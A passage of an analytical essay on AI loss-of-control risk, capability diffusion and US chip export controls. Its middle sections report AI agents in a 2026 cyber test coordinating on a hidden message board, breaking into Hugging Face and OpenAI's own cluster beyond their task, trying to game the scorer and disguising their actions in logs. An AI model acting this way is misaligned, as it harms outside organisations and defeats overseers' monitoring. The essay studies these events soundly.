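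The remedy is to keep the alternative, though it is expensive and looks wasteful while everything works. Stix and colleagues recommend asking before deployment whether a use is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It is hard to tell how far any country has gone in handing decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% at the end of 2024, but someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has not handed over a decision. The pressure to hand over decisions crosses borders even if the AI systems don't, because a company or an army that keeps slow human staff may fall behind a foreign rival that replaces them.

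Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect AI systems to acquire enough access and ability that a single bad event could set one off. That event could be misalignment or a malfunction, which might still happen if someone solved alignment. Their conclusion depends on the length of time considered. If the chance in any year is *h*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* at 0.5%, that gives about 5% over ten years and 39% over a hundred. Stix and colleagues do not estimate *h*. Their argument is a good reason to keep precautions in place permanently, but it doesn't show that the danger is close.

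### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems while trying to do well on a test. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates frontier models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

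The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

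OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

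METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours quickly joined in.

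Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They worked partly from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

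Some agents tampered with the records of what they were doing. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the agent had disguised at least one action as another. The cases METR noticed were small trials, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scorer, not people. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out having missed more skilful tampering.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message on the message board dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw one agent using the board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the server after it crashed on 4 July, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on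 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

OpenAI linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and disclosed it publicly the next day. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The detailed accounts followed on 26 August.

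The outside investigation had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the internal model, and let OpenAI remove non-public information, though METR states that any important removals are marked. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. People designed the inquiry and drew the conclusions, but they already needed AI to help them understand one week of AI activity.

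### Other companies, other countries

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed breaches by its models, Anthropic did the same. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest case took about three months or more to become public. A malicious package that Mythos 5 had placed in a public software library ran on 15 systems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents, with examples from all the major AI companies. Most were presumably minor, but their occurrence across companies makes it hard to blame the whole problem on one careless developer.

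OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are American companies, so the July attack is only indirect evidence that harm would cross national borders. The agents picked Hugging Face because it might hold information about the test, and they got in by using credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet and exploiting flaws in its software. A platform in Paris or Hangzhou with the same weaknesses would have been as easy to reach.

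Harm could spread further through shared software than through a direct attack. On 13 July agents altered some of Hugging Face's private source code and submitted the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release. If a harmful change were released, it could affect a platform's users in any country. The package from Mythos 5 did run on other people's machines, and a public software library has users around the world.

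Responding would also be harder across a border. Hugging Face could see the attack and close off its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. Although the two companies already did business with each other, they needed several days to work out that they were investigating the same incident. A hospital attacked by a foreign developer's agents might not know whom to call, or might get no answer. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September, which could shorten the delay if both sides use it. A national regulator can order its own hospitals to improve their security, but it can't order a foreign developer to switch off a model.

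### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Amodei thinks the July attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been equally misaligned but more capable. In September 2026, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing what such a swarm could do, without predicting that one will do it. He heads Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has an agenda for regulation, though he includes Anthropic among the companies that have had similar, less severe incidents.

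Whether a botnet persists depends on a race between spreading and cleaning up. Suppose a system hijacks new machines at a daily rate *s*, relative to the number it already holds, and defenders recover machines at a rate *c*. Starting from *N*₀ machines, after *t* days it holds

N(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*s* − *c*)*t*)

In a hypothetical case, an AI system has hijacked 100 machines, and defenders recover them at a rate of 0.30 per machine per day. If the system spreads at a rate of 0.25, about five hijacked machines remain after 60 days. If it spreads at 0.35, there are about 2,000. A modest gain in ability can turn a shrinking attack into a growing one, so a small incident is a poor guide to the size of the next. A modest improvement in defence can have the opposite effect, and AI can find and repair flaws as well as exploit them. In practice, growth would also slow as the easy targets ran out.

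The July attack gives evidence for both sides of this calculation. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to high-level access across several clusters, but Hugging Face shut them out within about two days of the first break-in. Spreading within one company is also much easier than spreading across the internet, because a company's machines share passwords and software. However, many machines on the internet belong to people who would never notice a hijacking.

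Ordinary hijacked computers could carry out an AI's instructions, but most could not run a frontier model. In July the models ran on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the runs, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. A lasting botnet directed by a frontier model would need stolen computing capacity in data centres, or a developer that failed to notice what its own computers were doing. The second possibility seems plausible, because OpenAI's agents spent two days inside Hugging Face and OpenAI did not find out until almost a week after they had left.

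The disaster would require agents that were both more capable and willing to do much greater harm. METR did not investigate whether these agents would have been willing. Agents pursuing a better test score have no obvious use for the whole internet, but these agents did move some way in that direction. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Alignment researchers have long warned that a system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire resources, and here a trivial goal was enough, though collecting passwords is still far from keeping power while people try to take it back.

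OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one of the internal model's training runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and training then reinforced them. Training reinforced break-ins here in the same way that it reinforced faked test results in the coding assistant described in the previous section. OpenAI also suspects that the message boards grew out of training that taught agents to work together. Other developers who train for persistence and teamwork should expect similar tendencies, though they may be better at catching them.

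### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics can first point out that the damage was small. Amodei himself says that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to replace credentials, an unpleasant but familiar problem for large internet companies. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, the incident looks like a deviation.

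The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, told the models to hack something and given some of them tasks that nobody could complete. It says the protections on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. An agent going too far in a hacking exercise does not show that an agent booking hotels would do the same. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He saw it as mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

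Ordinary security failures explain much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a news analysis for security professionals, emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the software server, and Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public. A company that made similar mistakes with human contractors would also have had trouble. On this reading, the remedy is better security, which developers already know how to build.

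All of this is right, but bad security and misalignment can both explain the failure. Weak security can go years without causing an incident if the software it contains does only its job, but an agent that tries every way out when it gets stuck will find the weakness. CyberScoop, which covers cybersecurity, reports that OpenAI itself concluded the failure was as much one of alignment as of security. The security explanation is also not very reassuring, because it means that every developer able to build such agents, in every country, needs good security. OpenAI missed the signs despite its wealth and large security staff.

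Sceptics such as James Lewis deny that AI poses an existential threat. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), which itself takes no positions, he criticises the brief American export controls on two Anthropic models and argues that such controls should rest on experience and evidence. He writes that officials can examine the harm missiles and chemical weapons have done, but that nothing comparable exists for AI. He also suspects that companies exaggerate the danger for publicity.

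Lewis wrote before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Officials now have a real case of a developer failing to contain its own agents, so they no longer have to rely on hypothetical examples of that. The case doesn't affect his point about existential danger, since nothing that happened in July came close to it. His standard of evidence is sensible for most technologies, but applying it strictly to loss of control would mean waiting for a case that people could not reverse, although smaller failures can provide evidence before then.

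Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, doubts that the systems will become capable enough. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports his view that large language models, which power today's agents, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, AI-led research should stall before people can no longer follow it, and a system that could outwit a determined government is a long way off. His view is less reassuring about break-ins, because the agents that reached Hugging Face's servers in July were language models without human-level general intelligence.

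Bengio and colleagues mention other sceptics who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In June the monitoring worked, and responders to the alert found the message board, but a person decided that the test could continue. Better software would not have changed that decision, though a rule requiring the test to stop might have. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards and has promised closer monitoring. Its staff will probably treat the next such alert differently. That is a point in the sceptics' favour, because organisations learn from small failures, provided these happen before large ones.

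The incidents support one part of the argument's third step fairly well, that harm could reach beyond the country where a system was built. Agents got out of their developers' test environments and into other organisations' systems by routes that would work just as well across a border. The incidents give much weaker support to the part about escaping human control, because people shut the agents down once they understood what was happening, and the harm was modest. Stronger evidence would be a system that kept running after people had found it and tried to remove it.

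## How the ability to build frontier AI spreads

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. Few developers could have built such agents in July 2026. How long the number stays small depends on how fast methods, models and chips reach other developers, and some of these spread much faster than others.

### Published methods and moving researchers

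Much of what a developer needs to know is public. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In 2022, DeepMind published its Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023. Any developer with enough chips could use both once its staff had read the papers.

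Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Barnett thinks fairly few people can meaningfully advance the frontier so far, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. The pool is growing, but estimates of how fast depend on who is counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector and roughly 140% for headcount at AI laboratories.

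A developer may also know a method without being able to use it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter chip controls, concedes that Chinese developers have world-class researchers. It argues that they lack the compute to run as many experiments as their American rivals, and so discover fewer improvements of their own.

### Falling compute needs

Algorithmic progress means that a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *C*₀ operations to train today will take

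C(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Researchers disagree widely about *g*. Barnett gives a range from 3 to 60.

The low end comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports its finding that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts *g* between 1.8 and 6.3. Other figures are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 in 2025, and a study of the falling price of running open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, arrived at 3.2. These figures add only limited support, because Amodei's is a guess and the other concerns the cost of running models.

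The high estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expected about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, although the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) falls in between. It looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute and found a median reduction of around 10× a year, but individual cases ranged from 2× to 400× and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

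Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Scher measures *catch-up* progress, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to reach a level someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows what works and can train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Catch-up is the right measure for studying spread, but the estimate then includes some distillation as well as better algorithms. It can also be too high if later developers have tuned their models to the tests.

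The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that relaxing some of them could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, developers get less of the progress from published papers than people assume, and those that can collect good answers from a stronger model get more of it.

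The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. It gives the time until a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 of the same chips.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needs per year | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pretraining | 2.7× | 7.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 3.0 |
| MIRI, Scher's expectation | 20× | 2.3 |
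| MIRI, figure in the title | 60× | 1.7 |

Small developers might have to wait longer than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the most important innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so someone with 100 chips may save less than the average, which comes mostly from large developers.

The leaders benefit from the same progress and keep adding chips. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. By the time the developer with 100 chips matched today's frontier, the frontier would therefore have moved far ahead. In a contest between states, that gap matters most. For loss of control, the absolute level of capability matters more, because a system that can copy itself to outside computers and hide is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere and might help with the defence.

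### Training a model and running it

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few.

A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let *N* be the number of parameters (the numbers in the weights) that the model uses at each step, and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining takes about 6*ND* operations, and writing one new fragment takes about 2*N*. Pretraining therefore uses about as much compute as writing 3*D* fragments. For a model trained on 15 trillion fragments, that is 45 trillion fragments, which a thousand copies of the model, each writing 50 fragments a second, would take nearly 30 years to write. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds to the compute needed for training.

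To run the model at all, a user mainly needs enough memory to hold it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, which a handful of the largest AI chips can hold. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

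Before a model is trained, an overseer can watch a small number of very large data centres. Once the weights exist, the overseer would have to watch every cluster big enough to run the model, which Barnett considers substantially harder. He is especially worried about models that can do AI research, because their owner could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running them.

One copy of a model is still much less powerful than a thousand, and the July attack involved hundreds of agents. Current models also do better when they have more compute to reason with. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only when it is run with a great deal of compute, large clusters may remain the only places where it can become dangerous.

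### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training run without the chips, data or researchers that produced it. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy. A developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At a megabit per second, the copy would take about three months, which gives the security staff more time to notice. Brown and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, which Barnett cites, that compression helps the thief.

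Ordinary training makes the weights harder to guard, because developers spread copies of the model over many chips and save many versions. Barnett adds that someone might extract weights by measuring the hardware from outside, and that a dishonest developer could take them from its own secure machines far more easily than an outsider could. Nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so if a government ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, foreign governments could not confirm that the developer had done so.

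The thief need not be a person, since the July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions, saving the answers (and the reasoning, where available) and training its own model to produce similar ones. American developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a rival distils those models.

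The accusations grew more detailed during 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get round its restrictions. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

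In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The US agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They describe a grey market of "transfer stations" that disguise where requests come from. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of such data.

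The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI lists both as released later, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have been referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies are also widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. That is a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it is irrelevant to whether abilities are spreading.

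Large-scale harvesting probably took place, since two competing companies and three agencies describe it in similar terms, though all of them have an interest in the outcome. How much it contributed is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The agencies refer to billions of word fragments. Ten billion would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 15 trillion in the example above, so distillation can't have replaced pretraining. It could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where a small number of very good examples can change what a model can do.

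Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 did not take full control of its target in any of 41 attempts to hack a browser component, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One possible reason is that American developers' safeguards block the most dangerous cyber answers, so a distiller can collect few of them.

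Developers can slow distillation. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data harvested from its models by around 90% to 99%. The same article reports anonymous, publicly unverified claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to GPT-6 Astra. Martindale notes that a distiller can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop. Distillers still need enough compute to train on the data.

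### Open-weight release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can obtain them without stealing them. Researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models by comparing each open-weight model with earlier closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study. This method favors open-weight models, since their scores only have to be close enough that the difference could be chance. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The true gap may be wider still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private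 tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, looked only at cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The Institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The Institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also did little to optimize the open models' performance, so the results may slightly understate their abilities.

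The Institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April. Later results suggest that they haven't yet. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

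A model's estimated lag behind the frontier can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of model. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier overall, while on UK AISI's short cyber tasks it was only five months behind.

Even with a lag of several months, everyone gets access to a capable model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

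Unlike theft, open release is a decision that the developer can change. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, the measured lag could grow while the number of developers able to build frontier models stays the same or rises.

### Chips made outside the controlled supply chain

The ability to make high-end AI chips spreads most slowly. A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips, and the factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett writes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

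China has tried for years to build its own supply. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories cannot get the most advanced circuit-printing machines and struggle to make fast memory in quantity. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for tighter controls, but Chinese executives also name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint. (Foreign chips also reach Chinese developers through smuggling and licensed sales.)

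The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, which offsets some of this disadvantage. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the compute would reach that capability about three years later if the requirement fell threefold a year, and about 17 months later if it fell tenfold. A government could shorten the delay by putting a large share of its chips into a single training run. Chatham House argues that DeepSeek worked around the hardware limits through better use of memory and synthetic data.

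Distributed training could also help spread the ability to build frontier AI. It splits one training run between separate clusters, so a developer doesn't need all its chips in one place. According to Barnett, frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it. It would make a large training run harder to spot, though the developer would still have to obtain the chips.

### When a misaligned model spreads

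The developer of a closed model can read its reasoning, log its actions and shut it off. Once other people have the weights, they decide whether to do any of this. UK AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and it got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. Removing safeguards is usually treated as a misuse risk, but it also matters for misalignment. Someone who gives a downloaded model access to a company's servers may have none of OpenAI's monitoring, and even OpenAI missed the signs for weeks.

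Faults can spread along with abilities. A copy of a model's weights has the same faults as the original. In distillation, a new model learns from the old one's answers, which may include shortcuts and false reports that nobody noticed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 1% share of flawed data made some models less honest, which suggests that even a small number of bad examples could do harm.

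Those experiments also cast doubt on the American agencies' advice that companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. This may protect the companies' lead, but if the altered answers contain subtle mistakes, they resemble the data that made Liu and colleagues' models more dishonest on unrelated subjects. Nobody seems to have tested whether the countermeasure has this effect. If it does, the United States would be making Chinese models less trustworthy as well as weaker.

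Copying models also changes how risks combine across developers. If ten developers each run an independent 5% risk of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If all ten instead build on the same model, and the only danger is a 5% chance that this model has a serious fault, the chance of any failure is 5%, but if the fault exists, all ten have it. A single repair could fix all ten systems if every developer installed it.

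If thousands of people had already downloaded the main model behind the July attack, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a warning, because no one could have forced them to stop using it.

### The case for openness

Open weights also help people find faults. The researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory could retrain models from four companies because the weights were available, and UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. A company that keeps its model closed decides who may examine it and how closely. Users of an open-weight model can keep their data private and don't have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw it.

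Defenders benefit too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

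If only two or three companies can run the most capable AI systems, everyone else depends on the decisions of those companies and the governments with authority over them. Chatham House warns American allies against relying for their security on AI they don't control. It also argues that a system is harder to corrupt or bring down when no single actor controls every layer.

These are strong arguments for releasing models whose worst failures people can contain. They are weaker for a model that might resist human control, because outside researchers could find the fault only after thousands of copies were circulating. Developers can get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving selected researchers access to the weights before release, but the developer still chooses the researchers, and this does little to reduce the concentration of power.

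## What export controls restrict, and how much delay they have bought

Advanced chips spread more slowly than anything else a developer needs, and American export controls have concentrated on them since 2022. Officials expect licence rules to reduce a country's supply of chips, so that its developers have less compute for training and their models are weaker or arrive later. Each of these effects is incomplete, because smugglers and domestic factories replace some of the lost supply, companies without chips can rent time on someone else's, and developers can learn to get more capability out of the compute they have.

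### From chips to weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, released the first broad chip rules on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes new restrictions on chipmaking and supercomputers in China and a ban on Americans helping certain Chinese chip factories, even with goods that American law does not otherwise cover. The rules also covered products made abroad with American technology. Without that extension, they would have achieved little, because factories in Taiwan make most American-designed AI chips.

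The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so a designer could legally avoid the restriction by slowing the connections. BIS dropped the second condition in October 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the new thresholds, which use total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip packs its performance into a small enough area. The area test is meant to stop buyers from ordering a larger number of small chips instead.

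BIS normally refuses applications to send such chips to China. The 2023 rules also require a licence to send them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad, for example in Dubai or Frankfurt. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to models through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Eighteen close allies had preferential access to chips, countries under American arms embargoes had almost none, and all others faced a cap. The rule also required a licence, for the first time, to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, wanted to keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of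 our foreign adversaries". Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and predicted that it would squander America's advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

Open-weight models stayed outside the rule. Export law generally exempts software and information in the public domain, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI also notes that authorities can hardly detect the transfer of a model, because nothing passes through customs. They need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

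The Diffusion Rule's main duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them, so nobody ever had to comply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights from its control list. As of December 2026, then, the United States has detailed rules on chips but no control-list entry for the model weights trained on them.

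The Trump administration kept the older chip rules but loosened them for some products. According to Chatham House, the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 and put a 25% tariff on the chip. This was a large exception, because the H200's TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the 4,800 threshold. China has not taken full advantage of it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200 to push demand towards Chinese suppliers, although the chip is better than the domestic ones available to them.

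### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose much higher among importers of the best American chips than their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built there to sell computing power to China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, though companies have less reason to smuggle chips when they can rent them legally.

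The law on renting chips was unclear. The 2023 rules covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether a rental contract counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026 with a rule that took effect the day it repealed the Diffusion Rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 750 running at 40%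 of full speed would complete just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. This is about a tenth of what a large training run uses today. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power for experiments, fine-tuning and running finished models, but not for frontier pretraining.

The threshold also covers linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting one job between sites. It applies to chips already installed, too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts serving a restricted customer, its operator needs permission from then on. Operators who already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Suppliers must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier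 knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

How strict the rule is in practice will depend on BIS, which reviews data-centre applications case by case and could approve many of them. Its authority is also open to question. WilmerHale observes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that renting out such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, though some companies have built a business on it. The rule is only weeks old, so nobody can yet measure its effect on Chinese developers.

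### The order against Mythos and Fable

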